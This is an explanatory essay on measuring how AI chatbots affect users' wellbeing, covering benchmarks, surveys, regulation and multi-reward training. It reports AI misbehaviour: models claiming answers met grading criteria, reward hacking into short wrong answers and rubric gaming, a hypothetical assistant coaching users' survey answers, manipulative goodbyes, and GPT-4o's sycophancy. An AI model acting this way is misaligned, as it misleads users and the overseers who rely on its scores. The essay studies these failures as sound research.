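HumaneBench tests how easily instructions can make a model stop behaving well. Its developers, Building Humane Technology, wrote 800 scenarios and scored models' answers on eight principles, including respect for the user's attention and healthy relationships (Rumage, 2025, *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*). They tested 15 models first with no special instructions, then with instructions to prioritise the principles, and finally with instructions to disregard them.

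By default, all 15 models behaved acceptably on most of the principles. ForkLog reports that ten of them became harmful when told to disregard people's wellbeing. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave well. Developers have since released newer models, so these results are no longer a guide to which model to choose, but they still show why testing a model alone is not enough. Many companion apps run on other companies' models, and the app's owner writes the instructions. A model that does well by default could behave quite differently inside an app whose owner has instructed it to keep people talking.

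ImpactBench includes tests from both HumaneBench and the Flourishing AI Benchmark, so the three benchmarks are not independent. A model that did well on all three would have passed some of the same tests more than once.

Specialised mental health tests draw more heavily on clinicians. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes another, Mpathic's mPACT, in which trained psychologists themselves talk to the chatbots. Both companies have an interest in the results, because OpenAI's benchmark covers its own products and leading AI companies pay Mpathic to help improve their models.

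### Asking users

In *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, Amanda Ngo proposes asking people how each conversation with an AI affected them and publishing the results as a ranking of products. The questions draw on several accounts of wellbeing, covering how the conversation made users feel, whether it left them feeling more able to make their own choices, and how far they achieved what they wanted. Ngo argues that this is a reasonable compromise between following people for years, which is difficult, and testing a model's behaviour, which is useful only if someone shows that the behaviour is associated with wellbeing.

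This is a clear improvement on a thumbs-up, because users can say that they enjoyed a conversation but didn't get what they came for. But it can't detect harm that builds up slowly, such as the loss of friends. The dashboard also relies on volunteers, who may be unusually enthusiastic or angry. A company could improve its ranking just by encouraging satisfied customers to take part.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* describes a larger project that reduced the problem of volunteers by recruiting 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain. Participants compared 28 models on five dimensions. The results show which models different groups preferred after talking to them, but not how the participants' lives went afterwards.

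For its AI index, the USC Neely Center repeatedly surveys a nationally representative panel of Americans about whether they use AI, what they use it for, and what good and bad experiences they have had with it. Members of the panel, called the Understanding America Study, also answer surveys about other parts of their lives. Researchers could therefore check whether people who report bad experiences with AI later become less satisfied with their lives, although the survey alone couldn't show that AI was the cause.

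The wording of such questions affects what they reveal. In a survey of 500 American language model users, Imagining the Digital Future (2025) found that 33% had felt they were becoming too dependent on the models, and 21% had felt manipulated. Those answers are more informative than a star rating, but they too include only problems that people had noticed.

### Assessing whole lives

The broadest of these tools is IEEE 7010, a standard for assessing how AI and other autonomous systems affect wellbeing. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published it in 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Musikanski and Havens, in their paper *IEEE 7010*, describe it as one of the first international standards on the social and ethical effects of AI. The standard is still active, and companies follow it voluntarily.

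The standard covers twelve domains. Six concern the person directly (life satisfaction, feelings, psychological wellbeing, health, education and work), and six concern the person's surroundings (community, culture, the economy, government, human settlements and the environment). A company first identifies the people its product might affect, including those who don't use it, and consults them. It then chooses indicators from the domains, collects data, uses the results to improve the product, and repeats the process.

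For a companion chatbot, consulting people who don't use the product could include speaking to users' partners, whom the behaviour benchmarks don't cover. But the company chooses which indicators to include, and the standard sets no minimum score. Results are also hard to attribute to the product, because so much else affects a person's wellbeing.

The Gradient suggests that language models could help by interviewing users about how a product has affected them. An interview could cover more than a rating does, and users might confide in a chatbot. But letting a companion chatbot conduct interviews about itself would be unwise, since users attached to it may not want to hurt its feelings.

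### Does supportive behaviour leave people better off?

A model could encourage users in every test conversation to see friends, yet its real users might still spend their evenings talking to it. ImpactBench acknowledges that its measures are behavioural proxies and calls linking the scores to real outcomes an essential next step.

There is some evidence that particular chatbot behaviours have immediate effects on people. Manipulative goodbyes kept users talking longer, and flattery made them less willing to apologise after a quarrel. But when Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth for a month, users' attachment changed while their emotional and social health did not. A benchmark that scored warmth as supportive, or as dangerous, would have predicted a change in health that the trial didn't find. None of these experiments tested whether a model's overall benchmark score predicts how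 its users fare.

Medical researchers have long known that improving a warning sign doesn't always help the patient. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. The benefit seemed obvious, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die, but a large trial then found that the drugs increased deaths. Nobody knows whether anything similar is true of supportive chatbots.

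To validate a benchmark, researchers would need to randomly assign people to models with different scores and follow them for several months. They should measure loneliness, time with other people and how well participants do tasks without AI help, as well as satisfaction with the chatbot. They should also check how often the tested behaviours occur in participants' real conversations. If users almost never ask a companion chatbot for medical advice, its scores on giving a diagnosis will be a poor measure of its effect on them.

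Such a study would need roughly 1,570 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between two models, about the size of the loneliness result in the deactivation experiment. Comparing ten models would take about 15,700 people, before allowing for dropouts. Even then, the researchers would have only ten scores to compare with ten average outcomes, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

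The models would also differ in ways that the benchmark doesn't measure, such as how well they write or remember. Starting with one model and changing a single behaviour, as Kirk and colleagues did, would be cheaper and more informative. For example, half the users could get an assistant that asks for their own attempt before helping with homework. If their unaided test scores improved, that would support including this behaviour in a benchmark, but not the other 808 behaviours in ImpactBench.

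### Who holds the data

A complete wellbeing dashboard would need data from both AI companies and the researchers and statistical offices that study people's lives. Companies have usage data and chat logs, but they usually don't know whether a user is lonely or has lost a job. Researchers and statistical offices ask people about such things but don't have the chat logs.

Some AI companies have begun to share information and access with outside evaluators. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce tested 77 versions of AI models with simulated users in mental health crises. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how real people seek support from ChatGPT and Claude, which made the simulations more realistic. Both companies and Google DeepMind also let Transluce study how their consumer apps differ from the versions that outside evaluators usually test. This access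 is useful, but it depends on the companies' goodwill, and information about conversations doesn't show what happened to people afterwards.

Linking a user's conversations to her survey answers would reveal more but intrude further on her privacy. The combined file could show that she is depressed, what she has said about her husband, and where she works. But most dashboard indicators don't require anyone to read her messages. With her consent, the company could send researchers only her hours of use under a random code, and she could answer their survey under the same code. This would keep her conversations from the researchers and her answers from the company.

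Publishing only totals protects privacy less when groups are small. If the only two teenage users in a village both report severe loneliness, anyone who knows them can work out what they answered. Statistical offices commonly withhold figures for very small groups, and a chatbot dashboard could do the same. Asking for consent also affects who is in the data. Only about a fifth of participants in the first Character.AI study shared their chat histories, and people with something to hide may have been more likely to refuse.

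### What regulators ask for

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI's owner, to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement and, as Rumage reports, how they measure, test and monitor harm to minors. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders did not set a standard for measuring wellbeing or create a continuing duty to publish results.

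California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, has been in force since January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. As passed, the law requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, including how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year.

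The number of crisis referrals will be hard to interpret. If one company reports 10,000 referrals and another 2,000, the first may have more users, recognise crises better, or have a chatbot that makes people worse. Publishing the number of users would help with the first possibility. To separate the other two, someone would need to check a sample of conversations for missed crises and find out how users were doing before they started using the chatbot. Referrals are important to count, but the law doesn't also require operators to find out whether they helped.

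### An example dashboard

The following example dashboard is for a general-purpose assistant that some people also use for companionship. Nobody has tested the dashboard as a whole.

| Indicator | Source | Frequency | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, 0–10: average, and share answering 3 or lower | Independent survey | Every six months | Slow to change; people adapt |
| Loneliness, on a standard scale | Independent survey | Every three months | People may not admit it |
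| Meetings with friends and family in the past week | Independent survey or diary | Every three months | Counts dull and valued meetings equally |
| Skill without the assistant | Short test | Yearly | Covers only a few skills |
| Tasks that nobody had to redo | Company logs and a follow-up question | Monthly | A finished task may not benefit the user |
| Trouble cutting back on use | Independent survey | Every three months | Misses problems users haven't noticed |
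| Harmful behaviour in test conversations | Outside evaluators | Before each release | Simulated users; no proven link to wellbeing |
| Hours of use | Company logs | Monthly | Neither direction is clearly good |

The company could get the last two figures within days of finishing a new version, but the first four would take months. So it would have to release the version before it knew most of what the dashboard was meant to show. It could learn more from the release by giving the new version to some randomly chosen users several months before the rest and comparing the two groups' answers.

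The survey also has to include people who have stopped using the assistant. Suppose 1,000 users each rate their lives 6, and the assistant then lowers the ratings of 200 of them to 3. The average falls to 5.4. But if those 200 people quit and the survey covers only the remaining 800, the average stays at 6.

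## Whether optimising many measures is safer than optimising one

The example dashboard is meant for judging an assistant, but a company that had one would be tempted to train on it. The company could reward the assistant for raising life satisfaction, reducing loneliness and finishing tasks together, hoping that the assistant can't game every measure. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how measures fail when an assistant is trained to improve them.

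### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure happens because every measure contains some error, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing the score that error has raised the most. Suppose a company surveys the users of ten versions of a chatbot that are all equally good for mood, and the survey is typically off by 0.1 points. The version with the highest score will appear about 0.15 points better than the average one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as what seems to be the easiest kind of failure to overcome, because an analyst who knows how noisy a measure is can discount high scores to match.

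In extremal failure, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Users who look forward to their next chat may tend to be those the chatbot helps, but a chatbot trained hard to raise that feeling could leave users with little else to look forward to. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true value plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the problem stays mild. If huge errors are more common than huge true values, then among the very top scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value.

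Causal failure happens when a system optimises something that accompanies a benefit but doesn't produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and the chatbot then pads its answers without improving them.

Adversarial failure occurs when someone or something games the measure. For example, a chatbot might remind users, shortly before a survey, how well their lives are going. *Scaling Laws* describes its own models as too weak for this to be likely in its experiments. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in training increasingly claimed that its answers met the grading criteria, even when they lacked the explanation the user had asked for. The model needn't have planned this, since training reinforces any claim that the grader rewards.

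Extra measures reduce random error, because independent errors partly cancel out. They also help with padding if one of them detects it, but they help with gaming only if faking good scores on all of them is harder than earning those scores.

### A weighted sum is still a single target

Training has to compare replies to decide which to make more likely, so it usually combines all the rewards into one number per reply. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show that this loses information about which rewards a reply earned. They trained models on maths problems with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. A correct answer that fails on format and length scores 1, and so does a wrong answer that only has the right format, so training treats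 them the same. A geometric mean would rank some replies differently, but it also produces one number, and training raises that number in whatever way is easiest.

In one training run, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 within five steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 26% to 9%. The model had learned to give short, neatly formatted wrong answers, which scored well even though none of the three rewards was faulty. Once such answers dominated, the model produced few correct ones for training to reinforce, which made recovery difficult.

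Yuan and colleagues also tried moving weight during training towards whichever rewards were lagging, unstable or no longer improving. These are the results for a model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over three sets of maths problems:

| | Accuracy | Average of accuracy, format and length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56 | 46 |
| Fixed, equal weights | 38 | 75 |
| Shifting weights | 61 | 67 |

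A manager who looked only at the last column would release the version that had become much worse at maths.

When rewards are added together, those that vary most from one reply to the next can also dominate training. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that a common training method tended to ignore rewards with little variation, so it made a model's translations more readable but neglected their faithfulness to the original. A single reply rarely changes a user's life satisfaction, but it can easily change whether they give a thumbs-up. If a company added these two measures together, training would probably favour the thumbs-up.

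### Rewarding only what someone can measure

Every dashboard leaves something out, and economists have studied how strong rewards affect the parts of a job that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

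In the model, a worker divides her attention between several tasks, and the more attention she gives one, the harder it is to attend to the others. She will do some work for a fixed wage and divide it as her employer asks. If the employer can measure only one of two tasks and starts paying for results on it, time spent on the other costs the worker money, so she drops it. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even if the worker doesn't mind financial risk.

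When the tasks compete less fiercely, a weak reward can be best. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of risk, the best payment for a unit of measured work is:

payment = *B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂

Here *B*₁ is the value of that unit, *B*₂ is the value of a unit of unmeasured work, and *d* is how many units of unmeasured work it displaces. If *B*₁ is 10, *B*₂ is 12 and *d* is 0.6, the employer should pay 2.8 for a unit of measured work worth 10. If *d* is 1, the formula gives −2, so the employer should discourage the measured work. If doing one task makes the other easier, *d* is negative and the employer should pay more than 10.

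This applies most directly to a company's staff. A bonus for raising users' mood scores would draw designers away from work that protects users' friendships, unless happier users also see more of their friends. A chatbot doesn't want money or get tired, but the argument can still apply because conversations have limited time and replies have limited space. Rewarding one use of that time or space can displace others. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to a fixed wage is training only lightly on the mood score and otherwise relying on the model's existing behaviour.

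Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can also restrict competing activities when the desired activity is hard to reward. A company that can't measure friendship well could still forbid its chatbot from making users feel guilty about going out.

Their theory also helps explain who can safely have strong incentives. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profits. A franchisee who ruins the restaurant's reputation for a quick profit loses money later. A chatbot company doesn't lose much when a user's friendships decline, so by this reasoning it should be wary of strong incentives for short-term results.

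### Leaving out even one thing that matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a harsher result about a machine that never stops optimising. They assume that a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but that the machine's target includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so eventually the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. If it settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its target will be at its lowest possible level, because until then the machine can lower that attribute further to raise one in its target.

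Their main theorem gives conditions under which the person ends up worse off than any given level, however low. One condition is, loosely, that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This can hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less than the last, or requires giving up more of other attributes. The other condition is that something missing from the target can fall low enough to do serious damage. If both hold, the number of attributes in the target doesn't matter, so a target with 50 indicators can fail in the long run just as one with two can.

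"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's wellbeing, but reward it only for the first two. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8, the total is 17.6. As the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and wellbeing to revenue and engagement quality, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and wellbeing reach zero. A trial that ended at the peak would have shown only the rise.

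Real training differs from the theorem in ways that make the result less alarming. Training stops after a finite number of steps. A better model may also give better advice without harming the user's friendships, since the two conflict only once such improvements run out. Some losses also have a limit, because nobody can spend fewer than zero evenings with friends, though losing all of those evenings would still harm many people.

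Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to stop the machine from affecting anything outside its target, so that every gain in the target is a real gain. This is hard when nobody can list everything outside the target. The second is to revise the target regularly so that it includes whatever the person would currently gain most from, relative to the resources it takes. If a user's friendships decline while her mood improves, friendship should replace mood in the target. Revision is guaranteed to help only if the machine changes the world slowly between revisions and never destroys anything for no gain. Without that last assumption, the only safe choice is to switch the machine off at once. Combining the two remedies can, in theory, lead to the best possible state, but a company can revise its target in time only if somebody monitors what the target leaves out.

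### Nine units of effort

Suppose an assistant has nine units of effort to divide between task help (*h*), the user's mood (*m*) and her friendships (*f*), and that its true value to her is:

value = √*h* + √*m* + √*f*

The square roots mean that each further unit of effort on the same thing does less good. The result depends on what the company rewards:

| What training rewards | Effort on *h*, *m*, *f* | True value |
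|---|---|---|
| Task help | 9, 0, 0 | 3.00 |
| Task help and mood | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 |
| All three | 3, 3, 3 | 5.20 |
| Task help and mood, with at least one unit on friendships | 4, 4, 1 | 5.00 |

More measures give a better result here, as supporters of dashboards would expect, but friendships still get no effort when mood is added. A floor of one unit, meaning a minimum that training must respect, achieves about four fifths of the gain from fully measuring friendship. The company doesn't have to set the floor precisely, because any floor between zero and eight units gives a better result than none.

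The table assumes that the company can see how much real help the user's friendships get. In practice it would probably use a survey, and the assistant could raise her answers by coaching her, for example by telling her how popular she is. Suppose a unit of coaching raises the friendship score as much as two units of real help but does her friendships no good. Training on all three scores then puts 2.25 units into task help, 2.25 into mood and 4.5 into coaching:

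measured value = √2.25 + √2.25 + √(2 × 4.5) = 6

true value = √2.25 + √2.25 + √0 = 3

The dashboard's scores are higher than ever, but the user is no better off than if the company had rewarded task help alone, because half the effort has gone into influencing her survey answers.

| What training rewards when coaching is possible | Measured value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| All three scores | 6.00 | 3.00 |
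| Task help and mood, with a floor on the friendship score | 5.12 | 4.12 |
| Task help and mood only | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The floor does less damage than the sum because half a unit of coaching meets it, and the assistant gets no reward for coaching further. Leaving friendship out of training would be slightly better still. If coaching raised the score less than real help did, the assistant would not coach, and rewarding all three would again be best. So before adding an indicator to a training target, a company needs to know whether faking an improvement in it is easier than producing a real one.

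### Panels of reward models

Machine-learning researchers can measure this kind of loss by training a chatbot against one reward model and grading it with a better one not used in training. Typically, both models' grades rise at first, then the first model's grade keeps rising while the better model's grade falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

An early defence was to use an ensemble of several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) tested cautious ways of combining their scores, such as using the lowest. With one standard training method, this always reduced overoptimisation. Combining it with a small penalty for drifting from the original model prevented overoptimisation without reducing performance.

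Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. Their ensembles of reward models beat single models, especially when the members differed from the earliest stage of training onwards. But the chatbot still learned to exploit errors that all the members shared.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how little an extra judge can add. If *J* judges make errors of similar size, with an average correlation of *ρ* between them, averaging their scores reduces error as much as this many independent judges would:

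effective number of judges = *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, ten judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two. Afrin and Shihab also prove that agreement among the judges cannot rule out a shared error, because the scores would look the same whether the judges were all right or all wrong in the same direction. Finding such an error requires an outside source of information.

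Life satisfaction, loneliness and sense of purpose are all measured by asking the user, so anything that makes her answer more cheerfully could improve all three scores. Training an assistant on all three might therefore be little safer than training it on one. A test of what she can do without the assistant would add more protection than a fourth survey question, because the test's errors have different causes.

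### Floors, weights and gates

Training usually enforces a floor by adjusting the score's weight, which rises while the score is below the floor and falls once it is above. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used adjustable weights of this kind to keep the score from each of several reward models within the range where a higher score still meant a better answer. This improved the chatbot's evaluation results. The method prevents a score from going too high, which a floor alone doesn't do.

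A minimum set for one measure also tends to become the level that users get. In an experiment in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), training maximised safety while requiring a helpfulness score of at least −0.6473. Helpfulness rose from −0.8867 to −0.6479, almost exactly the minimum. A company that sets a minimum of one evening a month with friends should therefore not expect users to have two.

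Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, tested whether floors and other rules protect a hard goal from an easy one. They rewarded models for solving maths problems and for answering in under 200 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These are the results for their 4-billion-parameter model, counting a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was right:

| How training combined the rewards | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
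|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 310 |
| Equal weights | 22% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21% | 9 |
| The lower of the two rewards | 22% | 9 |
| Adjustable weights, adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues | 22% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58% | 175 |

Under most of the rules, the model stopped reasoning and guessed. A short answer is much easier to produce than a correct one. Li and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a rule ends up favouring the easier goal if it treats both goals alike and gives credit for meeting just one. Lowering the weight on the easy reward did not reliably prevent this. In another test, which rewarded negative numbers as final answers, the 90–10 split preserved the larger model's accuracy but reduced the smaller model's to 4%.

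The scoring in the last row rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. A wrong answer earns nothing, a correct long answer earns half a point, and a correct short answer earns a full point. This scoring kept most of the accuracy and cut the length by 44%.

The failure of adjustable weights here doesn't contradict Moskovitz and colleagues' results, since the rewards were very different and Li and colleagues deliberately chose easy ones. But it shows that a floor inside training isn't guaranteed to hold, because the model learns from a weighted sum at every step and only the weights change. A company can apply a stricter floor at release by refusing to launch any version that falls below it.

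Gates would be hard to use for wellbeing. For example, a company could count improvements in mood only for users who see their friends as often as before, but it would not learn whether they do until months later, whereas a computer can check a maths answer at once. Li and colleagues also assume that one goal clearly comes first. People disagree about whether that goal should be life satisfaction, friendship or something else, and a gate based on a survey answer would reward coaching users on how to answer.

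### Scoring with long checklists

The closest current practice to training on a dashboard is training on a rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular question. An AI judge marks which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. The rubrics they analysed had about 26 criteria per question.

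In the main medical test, three leading AI models compared answers from before and after training. They rated the trained model's answers better on 86% of questions when using the rubrics, but rated the original model's answers better on 78% when judging overall quality without them. After training, the answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

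A plausible reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Listing the facts a good answer mentions is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. The example dashboard for chatbots has a similar weakness, since nobody can list every way an assistant might make someone's life worse.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. With a weaker judge, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly ticked criteria early in medical training and 65% later. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The 86% and 78% results come from the run with the better judge. That judge ticked the criteria more accurately, but the list still left out much of what makes an answer good. The evaluators were also AI models, so they may share some blind spots, although they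 agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

Changing the criteria during training makes them harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric at every training step, so that no single trick would raise the score every time. They graded the models with a stronger judge that was not used in training. On science questions, their largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak when trained with the full rubric, and 16.4 points when trained with half the criteria removed at each step. Removing criteria therefore slowed the decline but did not stop it. When Li and colleagues tried the method with one hard reward and two easy ones, the model still exploited both easy rewards and lost much of its accuracy.

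In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to see when a model begins to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes an attempt to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. A company could adapt the first approach by adding a question that users could easily be coached to answer favourably to a trial survey, then checking whether its chatbot learns to coach them.

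### What the defences cost

Floors are easy to add if the company already has the measure, but they reduce performance on the main target because effort that goes to meeting the floor can't go elsewhere. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) found that loosening a limit on harm made the model more helpful but less harmless. Someone also has to choose the minimum. A floor on the share of users who see friends at least once a month would protect isolated people better than a floor on the average number of meetings.

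Rotating indicators takes little extra computation when one judge already scores all the criteria, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments. With surveys, the company would still have to collect every indicator. It would also have to rotate related questions together. If a dashboard has three questions about mood and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out in only 12.5% of rounds. In the remaining rounds, a chatbot that flatters people into a good mood is still rewarded for it. Yang and colleagues got better results when they dropped similar criteria as a group.

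Keeping an indicator out of training entirely gives a cleaner check, but the model then can't learn from it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token as the one used for training, so they could afford it only for occasional checks. A held-back indicator also becomes less reliable the more it is used to choose between versions. If a team tries 30 versions and releases the one that does best on the held-back survey, it has started optimising the survey, though more slowly than training would. Replacing the questions from time to time would help, but it would make results harder to compare from year to year.

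Training is less likely to distort measures of slow outcomes, such as whether users still have their friends a year later, because the results come long after the model has finished learning. These measures are also optimised less intensely, since a company that compares two versions a year makes one choice a year, while training adjusts the model after every batch of replies. But by the time a survey shows that a version has harmed friendships, millions of people may have used it, and the company may have replaced it with a model to which the finding doesn't apply. Companies still need faster measures for urgent problems, such as dangerous advice to someone in a crisis.

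Using a dashboard only for audit gives up the most opportunity to improve the chatbot directly. The company doesn't train on any of the indicators or tie bonuses to them, and outsiders collect the data. The best reason to accept this limitation is that the figures remain about as informative as they were before anyone tried to raise them. If an audit finds that users are losing touch with friends, designers still have to work out why and change something, perhaps by rewriting the chatbot's instructions or giving it better examples to learn from. An audit protects nobody if a bad result leads to no action, but one that can delay launches starts to steer development, which gives staff a reason to target its measures. Auditing a few launches at random, with questions the staff haven't seen, would keep some of the pressure to improve while making the measures harder to target.

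## What happened when organisations steered by several measures

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several measures at once. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reward signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it.

OpenAI then runs each new version on sets of test questions, tests its safety, and asks experienced staff to chat with it. OpenAI also gives it to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, which answers they prefer, and how much they use it.

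In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers illustrate how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.8. The honest reply wins as long as the main signal has more than half the weight. If that weight starts at 100% and three changes each take off 20 percentage points, the honest reply still wins after any one or two of them. After all three, the weight is 40% and the flattering reply wins by 0.64 to 0.56. Testing each change on its own would not have revealed the problem.

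OpenAI was also under pressure to get people to come back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by then. In the product test, users preferred one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. HH also did well on the test questions.

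None of the release checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. The only warning came from people who chatted with the model. OpenAI says some of its testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to flatter and to prolong conversations, and had set up a channel to discuss it. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, the company launched HH because the figures were good.

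HH reached all users on 25 April. Within two days OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on the third day it began restoring the previous version. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already acknowledged that the previous version was too flattering as well. A product test compares a new version with the current one, so a chatbot can become more sycophantic over several updates without any single test showing a large change.

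OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with users who tire of flattery, but not with those who come to believe it. The longer account, published on 2 May, announced more important changes. OpenAI would test for sycophancy before each release, take hands-on testing more seriously, and block a launch for bad behaviour even when the product test looked good.

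In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests for future models (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*). According to the company's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, the share of acceptable answers on the emotional reliance test rose from 51% for the August version of GPT-5 to 98% for the October version.

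That increase probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI used the same definitions of good behaviour to train the model and to track its performance. Clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations about emotional reliance found 42% fewer bad ones from the newer model than from GPT-4o. The two results aren't directly comparable, because they use different conversations and different older models, but the clinicians' judgement is further removed from the training. OpenAI has continued to expand its tests. Its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, from 2026, includes simulated users who try to provoke bad answers about mental health, and separate tests for teenagers.

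### Facebook's points for conversation

Facebook had tried to steer by wellbeing seven years earlier. In January 2018 it changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed, the stream each user sees. In the company's announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) said that posts from friends and family and posts that started conversations would appear higher. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that passively watching videos was worse for people's wellbeing than interacting with others, and that he expected time on Facebook to fall.

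The company needed a number for the ranking system to raise, and called it "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation of internal documents, describe the points:

| What a user did with a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Liked it | 1 |
| Reacted with an emoji, reshared it without comment, or replied to an invitation | 5 |
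| Wrote a significant comment or message, reshared it with text, or accepted an event invitation | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The score covered several kinds of behaviour, but like Bing's count of searches, it rose with activity whatever the reason. It did not measure whether conversations left anyone feeling better. Staff also set the weights in a rush. CNN Business quotes an internal note in which they asked how they could set them rigorously in little more than a month.

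Facebook's ranking system favoured posts that would raise the score, and publishers and political parties learned to write such posts. The online publisher BuzzFeed ran a list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. If Facebook counted every comment as significant, the comments alone would add as much to the score as 480,000 likes, before any multiplier.

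The change worked by the company's own measures. Time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Staff had worried about falling engagement before the change, so the company had a commercial motive besides wellbeing. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

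Facebook's researchers then found problems that the score did not capture. In surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. Researchers reported that false, toxic and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split between positive and negative to 80% negative.

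These documents are good evidence that the score rewarded angry posts, but weaker evidence about how it affected users' lives. The parties were estimating their own behaviour and may have been glad to blame Facebook for it. The documents also do not contain an experiment showing that the new ranking lowered people's wellbeing.

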